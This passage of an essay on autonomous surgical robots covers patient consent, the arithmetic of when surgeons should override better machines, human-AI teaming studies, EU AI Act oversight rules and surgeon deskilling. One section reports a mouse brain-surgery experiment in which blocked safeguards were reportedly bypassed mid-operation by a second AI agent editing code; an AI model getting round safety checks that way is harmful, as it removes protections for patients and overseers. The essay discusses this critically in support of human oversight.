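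A patient with scar tissue needs the figures for patients with scar tissue, because the machine is the riskier choice for them. A surgeon who gave them the overall averages instead would steer them towards the machine.

Now suppose there has been no trial, and the machine has performed the operation on only 50 patients, none of whom had a serious complication. The surgeon might then say:

"The machine has done this operation 50 times without a serious complication. That is too few operations to tell whether it is safer than I am. Its true rate of serious complications could be anywhere from close to zero to 7 in 100. The rate for surgeons is about 3 in 100."

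A machine exactly as risky as the surgeon would have a 22% chance of completing 50 operations without a complication. The surgeon cannot claim that the 50 cases show a complication rate of 1%, because even one complication in 50 patients is a rate of 2%. If the manufacturer's brochure lists 1%, the figure must come from somewhere else, such as a simulation or an earlier version of the machine, and the surgeon should find out where before repeating it.

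Chappell and Teven suggest that true informed consent might be impossible for a procedure that extensive experience has not yet shown to be safe. That seems too strong, because patients can agree to an uncertain risk if they know it is uncertain, as volunteers in trials do. Chappell and Teven's practical suggestion is better. For AI technology without FDA approval, they propose review by an ethics board or a special disclosure on the consent form.

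### When the patient refuses a better machine

Chappell and Teven discuss a hypothetical patient, Ms A, who has severe lymphoedema (swelling caused by poor lymph drainage) after treatment for breast cancer. Her surgeon, Dr B, recommends transplanting tissue from her abdomen and using an AI-assisted robot to collect it. The FDA has approved the robot only for urology. Ms A worries that a machine will perform parts of the operation by itself, even though Dr B will be in the room throughout.

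With so little evidence, her caution is easy to defend. Chappell and Teven then suppose that the AI-assisted operation has proved better and she still refuses it. They argue that Dr B should tell her the robot would probably give her a better result. If she understands this and still prefers the standard operation, Dr B should perform it or, if uncomfortable doing so, refer her to another surgeon.

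English law is similar. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* held that an adult of sound mind may choose among the available treatments, and recognised that the choice need not rest only on medical considerations. They also quoted guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. It says that a doctor may recommend an option but must not pressure the patient to accept it. A surgeon should correct a factual mistake, such as the belief that nobody can stop the machine, but should not keep repeating the complication rates until the patient gives in.

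In the invented operation, every 50 refusals would lead to one more serious complication on average. That harm matters, but the patients who refuse have chosen to take the extra risk. A surgeon who refuses to use the machine imposes the same extra risk on patients who may not know about it.

Patients may also want to accept the machine for some steps and refuse it for others. The surgeon can agree, but should explain that the trial's 1% complication rate applies only to the operation as the machine performed it there. Nobody would know the rate for the mixed version, and the extra handovers between surgeon and machine could introduce new risks.

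### When the surgeon prefers to operate by hand

Under the patient-based test, a surgeon who prefers to operate by hand would find it hard to justify not telling the patient that the hospital has a better machine. The machine is an alternative treatment, and a difference of two serious complications in every 100 operations would matter to many patients. A surgeon who said nothing because patients would choose the machine would repeat the mistake of Mrs Montgomery's doctor. The surgeon may still recommend operating by hand and explain why.

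Surgeons have more discretion over whether to mention the machine if experts disagree about it. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors may use professional judgement, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, to decide which alternatives are reasonable. They must then tell the patient about all the reasonable ones, including those they do not prefer. After a large, fair trial, few surgeons could claim that the machine was not a reasonable option for a typical patient. Under the American physician-based test, a surgeon might lawfully say nothing about the machine as long as most other surgeons did the same.

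The duty to mention the machine is less certain if only another hospital has it. Cohen finds it odd to require doctors to discuss every technology their hospital has not bought. But he points out that if only the users of AI have to disclose, the law could discourage hospitals from adopting it. A hospital with the machine would have to explain that surgeons can also do the operation, while a hospital without it could avoid awkward questions by saying nothing. A surgeon should at least mention the machine if the patient could reach it in time and the difference in results is well established, because a patient who doesn't know about it cannot ask for a referral.

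An injured patient might still lose in court, because a typical American claim would require showing that the patient, or a prudent person in their position, would have chosen the machine. In PwC's survey, 58% of British respondents were unwilling to let a better robot perform major surgery, so a court could not assume that every patient would have agreed. Evidence from the time of the consultation, such as a note that the patient had asked for the safest method, would help the claim.

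### When the only available surgeon no longer operates by hand

If the only surgeon within reach supervises the machine and no longer operates by hand, a patient who refuses the machine must travel elsewhere or go without the operation.

Cohen considers a similar future in which few or no doctors work without AI. Patients could still refuse, which would meet the formal requirement of consent. If AI produced better results across the board, he sees little reason to regret losing the older method, since patients have no right to tests that doctors have replaced with better ones. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* likewise referred to a choice among "available" treatments, and recognised that what doctors can offer depends partly on hospitals' decisions about resources. The right to refuse the machine therefore does not include a right to have someone operate by hand.

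LSU Law's *Alternative Treatments* explains why the patient may still feel forced. It describes a choice between treatment and no treatment as "inherent coercion" and says that emphasizing alternatives lets patients reject a treatment without rejecting their doctor. Here, a patient who rejects the machine also loses the surgeon.

Cohen's argument depends on the machine being better in all cases, but in the invented operation it is worse for patients with scar tissue. The hospital should refer those patients to a surgeon who still operates by hand. Other patients can consent freely if they know about the distant surgeon and can realistically get there. If they cannot travel, their agreement is still valid, as it is for any patient with only one treatment available, but the hospital should not take it as evidence that they preferred the machine.

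The local surgeon might offer, out of sympathy, to operate by hand, which could be worse for the patient than refusing. If lack of practice had raised the surgeon's rate to 8%, the patient would be choosing between 1% with the machine, 3% with a distant surgeon and 8% with the local one. A patient told only the trial's 3% would be agreeing to a much riskier operation than they realised.

Some patients will be unable to choose. ARPA-H hopes that autonomous robots will treat strokes in hospitals that have no specialist, and a severe stroke can leave a person unable to understand or answer questions. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors need not discuss the options with a patient who needs urgent treatment and cannot make a decision. Some of the first patients a machine treats without a surgeon present may therefore never have agreed to it.

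## When a surgeon should override a machine that performs better

After the patient has agreed and the machine has started, the supervising surgeon can override it by stopping it, changing its action or taking over. How closely surgeons watch, how fast they react and how much they trust the machine affect whether they override it in time. Whether hospitals should require surgeons to override the machine depends on whether overrides do patients more good than harm. A surgeon who catches most of the machine's mistakes could still leave patients worse off by interrupting it too often when it is operating safely.

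### Why success rates settle neither question

A surgeon with a serious-complication rate of 3% can still improve the results of a machine with a rate of 1%, much as a bad driver can warn a good one about a cyclist. A manager might argue that the surgeon shouldn't correct a machine that performs better, but the surgeon only has to notice some of the occasions when the machine is going wrong.

The surgeon may also have information that the machine lacks. The anaesthetist may have just said that the patient's blood pressure is falling, or the surgeon may recognise a kind of scar tissue that was missing from the machine's training data. But sometimes the machine has better information. Before each cut, the kidney robot estimated where the hidden part of the tumour lay, so a surgeon who thought a cut looked too deep could have been wrong.

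Whether a surgeon should override the machine depends on which of them is more often right when they disagree, and on how much harm follows when either is wrong. Most of the time they would do much the same thing, and those cases have no bearing on the decision.

An experiment with pictures and text shows that a machine's overall accuracy reveals little about when a person should override it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes the experiment, in which people saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's answers, they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone.

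People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 bird pictures. With the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If that holds in surgery, surgeons who are outperformed by a machine may also be worse at judging when to override it. But surgeons who avoid serious complications in 97% of operations are not close to guessing, unlike people who are right about 55% of hotel reviews.

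### When overrides do more good than harm

Suppose a machine left alone would seriously harm a share *e* of patients. The surgeon notices a share *d* of these failures in time and rescues a share *r* of the patients in those cases. Overrides then prevent harm to *e* × *d* × *r* of all patients.

The machine would have operated safely on the remaining 1 − *e*. In a share *f* of those operations, the surgeon overrides it anyway, and a share *h* of the patients interrupted in this way suffer serious harm as a result. These unnecessary overrides harm (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h* of all patients. Overriding helps on balance when

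*e* × *d* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*

Suppose the surgeon catches 60% of failures (*d* = 0.6) and rescues the patient in each of those cases (*r* = 1). The surgeon also interrupts 3% of safe operations (*f* = 0.03), and 3% of those patients come to serious harm (*h* = 0.03), which is the surgeon's usual complication rate in the invented operation. These numbers are also invented. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients.

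| Machine's failure rate | Unnecessary overrides | Harms without overrides | Harms prevented | Harms caused | Harms with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.15% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

In both the first and third rows, the surgeon would harm 30 of 1,000 patients if operating on all of them by hand. In the first row, the surgeon cuts the machine's harms roughly in half by watching it. In the third row, watching just as carefully makes the results worse, because the better machine leaves fewer failures to catch but still almost 1,000 safe operations that the surgeon could mistakenly interrupt.

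Overrides stop helping when the failure rate falls to *fh* ÷ (*dr* + *fh*), which is about 0.15% with these numbers. Reducing unnecessary overrides is an alternative to removing the surgeon. The last row shows that if training or a clearer display halved them, overriding would be worthwhile again at a failure rate of 0.1%.

It is optimistic to assume that the surgeon rescues every patient when they catch a failure, since a surgeon may see a torn artery at once and still be unable to repair it. If the surgeon rescued only half of these patients, the break-even rate would double to about 0.3%. Surgeons who are out of practice would rescue fewer patients and do more harm after taking over, so overriding would stop being worthwhile for them sooner as machines improve.

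A hospital would also find it hard to tell which row of the table applied to its machine. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails in fewer than 0.15% of operations, it would need about 2,000 consecutive operations without a failure. Even a machine with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have only about a 14% chance of such a run.

The average can also hide differences between patients. In the earlier invented breakdown of 1,000 patients, the machine harmed 9 of the 100 with scar tissue and 1 of the other 900. Suppose the surgeon watches every operation equally carefully, and patients whose operations the surgeon takes over have the surgeon's usual complication rate for their group. Overrides then prevent 5.4 harms and cause about 0.2 among the patients with scar tissue, while among the other 900 they prevent 0.6 and cause 0.7.

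Nearly all the benefit of supervision in this example therefore comes from the one patient in ten who has scarring. The surgeon should be quick to step in for these patients and slow to do so for others. If the hospital sends patients with scarring to a surgeon from the start, the machine will operate only on patients for whom this surgeon's overrides do slightly more harm than good.

### How ready the surgeon should be to step in

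To catch more failures, a surgeon usually has to interrupt more safe operations too, for example by stopping the machine at the first odd movement instead of waiting until blood appears. The table compares three surgeons, again using invented numbers, with *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.03.

| Surgeon | Failures caught | Safe operations interrupted | Net harms prevented per 1,000 if the machine fails in 1% | Net harms prevented per 1,000 if it fails in 0.1% |
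|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to intervene | 30% | 0.5% | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 60% | 3% | 5.1 | −0.3 |
| Quick to intervene | 90% | 10% | 6.0 | −2.1 |

The surgeon who intervenes most readily does the most good with the less reliable machine but the most harm with the better one. Only the surgeon who is slow to intervene helps at all with the better machine. A surgeon who learned to supervise on an early version of a machine would therefore have to become more reluctant to override it as it improved, which might feel like becoming careless.

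The same reasoning applies to a single decision. If the surgeon thinks there is a probability *p* that the machine is about to cause serious harm, taking over is worthwhile when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*. With the numbers above, this is true when *p* is over about 2.9%. The surgeon should therefore sometimes take over from a machine that is probably right, because failing to stop a serious mistake does far more harm than an unnecessary override.

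This also means a hospital should not judge surgeons by how often their overrides prove necessary. In the example with a 1% failure rate, the surgeon overrides the machine about 36 times in 1,000 operations. About 30 of those overrides are mistakes, but overall the surgeon's overrides prevent five more harms than they cause. Managers who saw only the mistakes might tell the surgeon to stop overriding.

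Forbidding overrides once the machine's failure rate fell below the break-even point would be too crude, because that point is an average over overrides made on vague unease and overrides made when an artery is visibly bleeding. Below it, hospitals could ask surgeons for stronger evidence before they intervene, such as bleeding, an alarm, or an instrument moving outside the approved plan. Surgeons also need to be able to stop the machine for reasons unrelated to its performance, such as a cardiac arrest. They need that ability after software updates too, because a new version may be worse than the one with the good record.

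Keeping doctors in a reviewing role costs money, as Froomkin and colleagues admit. In surgery, it could also harm some patients. In the third row of the first table, keeping the surgeon's overrides leads to 0.3 extra serious harms per 1,000 patients. A hospital might reasonably accept those harms to keep someone in the room who can deal with an unforeseen failure, but it should do so knowingly.

### What experiments show about people correcting machines

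The experiment with birds and hotel reviews was one of 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in their 2024 analysis. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is relative to the usual variation between results.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. For a hospital whose machine outperforms its surgeons, the most natural prediction from these experiments is therefore that a surgeon supervising the machine will get better results than the surgeon alone but worse results than the machine alone.

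In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

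AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this second analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check. They warn that the experiments differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular use. Still, the same pattern appeared in two largely separate sets of studies, so it would be unwise to assume that a surgeon and a good machine must do better together.

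People who work with a machine can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would lower the share of failures that surgeons catch. Vaccaro and colleagues describe people who treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for other information. They also describe people who ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. In surgery, that distrust would lead to more unnecessary overrides.

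The same surgeon might make both mistakes at different times. Many of the surgeons surveyed so far are sceptical of machines that work unsupervised, so unnecessary overrides might be common at first. After several hundred uneventful operations, automation bias may become the greater danger. A surgeon who supervises 100 operations a year would see about one failure a year if the machine fails in 1% of them, but only about one every ten years if it fails in 0.1%, and few people would stay alert for that long.

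Explaining the machine's behaviour might help, but the evidence conflicts. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. Newer systems may give better explanations, or the experiments that included explanations may have differed in some other way.

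Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In surgery, dividing the work would mean deciding before the operation which steps the machine will perform and which the surgeon will, so the surgeon would not have to second-guess every movement.

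This evidence is only indirectly about surgery. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised a person, who then made the decision. But a supervising surgeon has to interrupt a machine that is already acting, perhaps with only a second or two to decide. The participants also ranged from doctors to students and people doing small paid tasks online. In the 2026 analysis, the online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so surgeons might do better than the averages suggest.

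Experiments with surgical robots provide very little evidence about the numbers in the override condition. Nobody knows how many of the plans that the kidney robot's supervisor rejected would have been safe. In the rabbit experiment, the only attempted rescue succeeded, which is compatible with almost any rate of rescue.

Engineers could measure unnecessary overrides without putting a patient at risk. The kidney team, for example, could cast two identical copies of each artificial organ. When the supervisor rejected a plan on the first copy, the robot could carry it out on the second, and a pathologist could examine the cut surface to determine whether the supervisor had been right to reject it. This experiment would provide a measurement to replace the invented number, though it would not measure the harm that a takeover does to a living patient.

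### Ways to override a machine

How much an override helps also depends on what the machine lets the surgeon do. In the simplest arrangement, the machine displays its plan and waits for the surgeon's approval before each irreversible step, such as cutting a duct. Rejecting the plan does little harm because the step has not happened yet, and the surgeon has time to think. But surgeons cannot approve every movement this way, and they may start approving plans out of habit. If a machine makes ten cuts per operation and one operation in 1,000 includes a bad cut, the surgeon has to review 9,999 good plans for every bad one.

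Surgeons can also correct a machine without stopping it. The gallbladder robot SRT-H follows verbal instructions, so a surgeon can tell it, for example, to move an arm to the left, and it continues from there. An unnecessary override therefore does little harm, because nobody has to exchange instruments mid-operation. But speech is too slow to stop scissors that are already closing, and a correction works only if the robot interprets it correctly.

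The machine could instead sound an alarm when its instruments leave the planned path or its estimate of the anatomy becomes uncertain. Such alarms become less useful as failures become rarer, because a larger share of the alarms are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm sounds in 90% of operations that are about to go wrong and 5% of safe ones. About 15% of the alarms are real if the machine fails in 1% of operations, but fewer than 2% are real if it fails in 0.1%.

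By the earlier calculation, taking over is worthwhile when the chance of serious harm exceeds about 2.9%. An alarm from the less reliable machine would therefore justify taking over, but the same alarm from the better machine would justify only a closer look. After checking 50 false alarms, a surgeon may not look closely at the next one.

A machine also cannot warn about a mistake it does not detect. The software in the rabbit experiment usually misidentified the phase of the operation, so it would be unreliable for checking whether the operation was going to plan.

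A pause gives the surgeon time to find out what is wrong. A safe pause leaves the patient stable, for example with the instruments clear of the tissue and every cut vessel closed. Engineers can build such stopping points into the operation, but some failures will occur between them.

The last resort is a full takeover, in which the surgeon finishes the operation by hand. It is the only one of these measures that helps if the machine has broken down completely. It also does the most harm when unnecessary, and it requires a surgeon in the room who can still perform the operation.

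### Why stopping halfway can do harm

Pressing a surgical robot's stop button can be dangerous because a patient is often worse off in the middle of an operation than before or after it. An artery may be half cut, or a bowel open. In many operations to remove part of a kidney, the surgeon first clamps the artery. The clamp harms the kidney for as long as it stays on, and cutting the robot's power does not remove it.

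The riskier a takeover is, the surer the surgeon needs to be that it is necessary. If taking over at a dangerous moment would seriously harm 30% of otherwise safe patients, instead of 3%, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the machine is about to cause serious harm exceeds about 23%. A surgeon in doubt should sometimes let the machine finish a stitch or close a clip before stopping it.

In October 2026, an experiment on one mouse raised several of these problems. Exin Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in San Francisco, connected an AI agent to a motorised rig that can inject drugs into a mouse's brain. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, and this one ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The details come from Exin's account and its interviews with journalists, and Exin has not published the experiment in a scientific journal.

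The agent chose one of 19 gene therapies for the mouse's epilepsy, chose where to inject it, and moved the needle. A veterinary surgeon opened the skull, approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, after the system lost its connection, the agent calculated a target 34 mm along an axis on which the rig could travel only 30 mm, and the safety checks blocked the movement.

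The team reset the rig's reference point and told the agent to try again. The result was the same, and the agent would not make a third attempt. Someone had moved the rig by hand during an earlier pause, so the controller no longer had the needle's correct position. The team was wrong to tell the agent to try again, and the block may have prevented an injection in the wrong place.

A limit like this can catch only large errors. If the controller had been wrong by a millimetre or two, the target might have stayed within the rig's range, and the needle could have missed the intended part of the brain without triggering an alarm. The cause of the fault also shows that a pause or override can make the machine's plan wrong, so the machine should recheck its position after any human intervention before it moves.

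Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* reports that even the human operators could not bypass some of the safeguards, so someone had to change the code during the operation. Últimas Noticias' *Una inteligencia artificial eligió la terapia y operó el cerebro* notes that one source credits a researcher with the change, while *Wired* reports that a second AI agent made it without information that surgery was under way. If *Wired* is right, the team got around a careful safeguard by giving the job to software that lacked this crucial information. A hospital should require the same approval for changing a machine's code during an operation as for an irreversible cut.

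The safeguards also took time. Ocana-Santero, the company's chief executive, said the operation took about an hour instead of the usual 45 minutes or so because of the wait for human approvals, according to Felesteen's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يجري جراحة في دماغ فأر حي باستخدام ذراع آلية*, an Arabic summary of *Wired*'s report. Últimas Noticias attributes the delay to the fault instead. A safer injection may justify fifteen more minutes under anaesthetic, but a trial should record the extra time.

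Before using Sonnet 5, the company had tried two other Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5 completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but declined the live operation because something might cut off its output with the needle still in the brain. "Starting something I can't finish on an anesthetized animal is worse than not starting," it wrote, according to Tom's Hardware. The point is sound. If a lost network connection or a filter could interrupt a machine's software, the machine needs a way to withdraw safely before anyone lets it begin.

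The veterinary surgeon could always cut the rig's power, but an instruction to move the needle had to pass the safety checks. That is a sensible division for surgical machines in general, as long as the surgeon has another way to stop the machine, because cutting the rig's power would have left the needle where it was.

The company says the mouse recovered well, but nobody yet knows whether the treatment reduced its seizures. One animal with no comparison group is not enough to show that the safeguards made the operation safer.

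### What European law asks of the person supervising

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is unusual in setting rules for human supervision. Article 14 requires manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

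- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement matters most in an operating theatre, because a switch that freezes a robot with a vessel half cut would stop the machine, but not in a safe state. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such systems, which would include hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

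Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the machine. It does not specify when they should, and it does not require the manufacturer to show that overrides help patients, so a machine that surgeons constantly interrupted for no good reason could still comply. It is less clear how the article would apply to the robots that ARPA-H is funding to treat strokes where no specialist is available. A nurse could press the stop button, but nobody in the building could finish the operation, so the robot would have to bring itself to a safe state.

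The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these high-risk rules for medical devices until 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the rules cover devices that are AI systems, or that use AI as a safety component, if an independent body has to assess them before sale. A robot that follows a fixed program, as some bone-milling machines do, may not count as AI under the Act.

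Machines already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In 2030, a hospital could therefore be using a machine that never had to meet Article 14.

The rules may also be narrowed before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people to supervise.

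A second Commission proposal, part of a reform of medical-device law, goes further and would move medical devices to a different list in the Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The high-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to that effect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products on that list, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

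Manufacturers have pressed for a change of this kind. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe says it is disappointed that the Omnibus left medical technology under the high-risk rules, and argues for putting the requirements into medical-device law instead. Manufacturers would then have one set of rules. Patients would be as well protected only if the new rules kept the substance of Article 14, especially the safe halt.

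On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules suited to medical devices that use AI. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and supervising high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exempting devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

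The full Parliament was due to vote in the session of 14–17 December and would then have to negotiate with the member states' governments. Until they agree, a hospital buying an autonomous machine cannot count on Article 14 to guarantee a safe way of stopping it. The hospital would have to require one in the contract and ask the manufacturer to demonstrate it, preferably by stopping the machine mid-cut on an artificial organ.

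## How surgeons can stay able to take over

Even if a machine stops safely partway through an operation, the supervising surgeon normally has to finish it, and may be badly out of practice after months of watching.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who watches the process and takes over when something goes wrong. But hand skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy attempt to correct it. Operators take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual then.

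In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger rank surgical tasks on a five-level scale of complexity, with suturing at level four and stopping acute bleeding at level five. If engineers automate the easier tasks first, surgeons will still have to stop acute bleeding but could lose the manual skills they kept up by suturing.

If a surgeon supervises 300 operations a year and the machine tears a large artery in one out of 1,000, the surgeon would face such a bleed about once every three years. A surgeon operating by hand might not see many more of these bleeds, but would have handled the same instruments near the same artery 900 times in those three years.

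Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argues that people recall quickly only what they use often, and that they forget most of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Deskilling could likewise affect both the first surgeons to supervise autonomous machines, who may lose skills they have, and their successors, who may never acquire them.

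### Evidence from colonoscopy

Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skill fades. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in doctors who use AI. That study looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of these unassisted colonoscopies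 in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, which was no better than before it arrived.

However, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, so the patients may have differed from earlier ones and the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which could happen if those centres had had a lucky few months. The average number of advanced adenomas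 found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The result is therefore compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, but makes one as large as the Polish study's less likely.

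The two studies also tested different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using the software. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on it, since it did not help them find more polyps.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without the software. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that some of the software's developers were on the research team. It also wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in that study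 were experienced. In December 2025, Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied to letters about the Polish study, calling their work "hypothesis-generating" and asking for better trials.

The Polish study is the closer match for a supervising surgeon, who would use the machine regularly and have to manage without it at short notice. But colonoscopists who use the software still steer the instrument themselves, so the studies are better evidence about whether surgeons would notice a problem than about whether they could still operate. A surgeon who only supervises would also lose manual practice, so the effect on surgical skill could be larger.

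### Trainees who get less practice

Teleoperated robots have already made it harder to give trainees practice. *Comparing Single and Dual Console Systems in the Robotic Surgical Training* explains that only one surgeon at a time can operate a robot with a single console. A second console lets the teacher and the trainee swap control, but 54.4% of the 735 Italian trainees and young surgeons surveyed in *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties* had no second console at their hospital. In the same survey, 32.5% said experienced surgeons did not offer adequate tutoring. Of the 148 Dutch trainees in *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents*, 84.5% had received no robotic training in their own operating theatre.

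Trainees may underestimate how much robotic surgery they do. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared trainees' estimates of how much they had operated at the console with their measured console time at one American programme, and found that the estimates were too low. The Italian and Dutch figures also include no comparison with open surgery, so they show only that many trainees have limited access to robots.

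An autonomous machine would be worse for training than a single console, because neither the teacher nor the trainee would be operating. Trainees might learn something by watching a good machine, but the Norwegian trial offers little support for this. Its seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but after it was removed they did not improve significantly on their starting rate. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

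### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the machine tears an artery and the patient loses half a litre of blood a minute. After three minutes, the patient has lost 1.5 litres, nearly a third of an adult's blood, and is in serious danger. In those three minutes, the surgeon has to notice the bleeding, understand the state of the operation, reach the controls or the patient, and stop the bleeding.

Surgeons may find it hard to notice when they need to take over. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A surgeon may last longer, because an operation offers more to look at. Bainbridge also warns that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. For example, if a surgical robot kept suctioning away blood from a small leak,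 the surgeon would have a clear view and might not realize the patient was bleeding unless the robot also reported how much blood it had removed.

A surgeon who takes over from the machine has to work out what is going on. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. A surgeon who has been half watching has to work out which vessels are closed and where the artery runs while blood covers the view, whereas one who had been operating would already know.

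A surgeon at a console may be able to reach the controls within seconds if the robot still works. If the robot doesn't work, staff have to move its arms out of the way, and the surgeon may have to open the patient's abdomen. Khanna and colleagues want hospitals to have a protocol for this. Lost manual skill matters most in the last step, stopping the bleeding, because a clumsy attempt could tear the artery further.

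Nagy and Haidegger call time the most crucial factor in a handover, but say studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* describes a simulation in which a second console made it easier to swap control, but the researchers did not measure how quickly a teacher could step in. This table uses invented times to show how the delays add up.

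| Step | Surgeon in the room with one machine | Surgeon watching three rooms | Remote surgeon, robot and connection working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the bleeding | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Understanding the operation | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reaching the controls or patient | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stopping the bleeding | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
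| Total time | 100 seconds | 210 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Blood lost | 0.8 litres | 1.75 litres | 0.9 litres |

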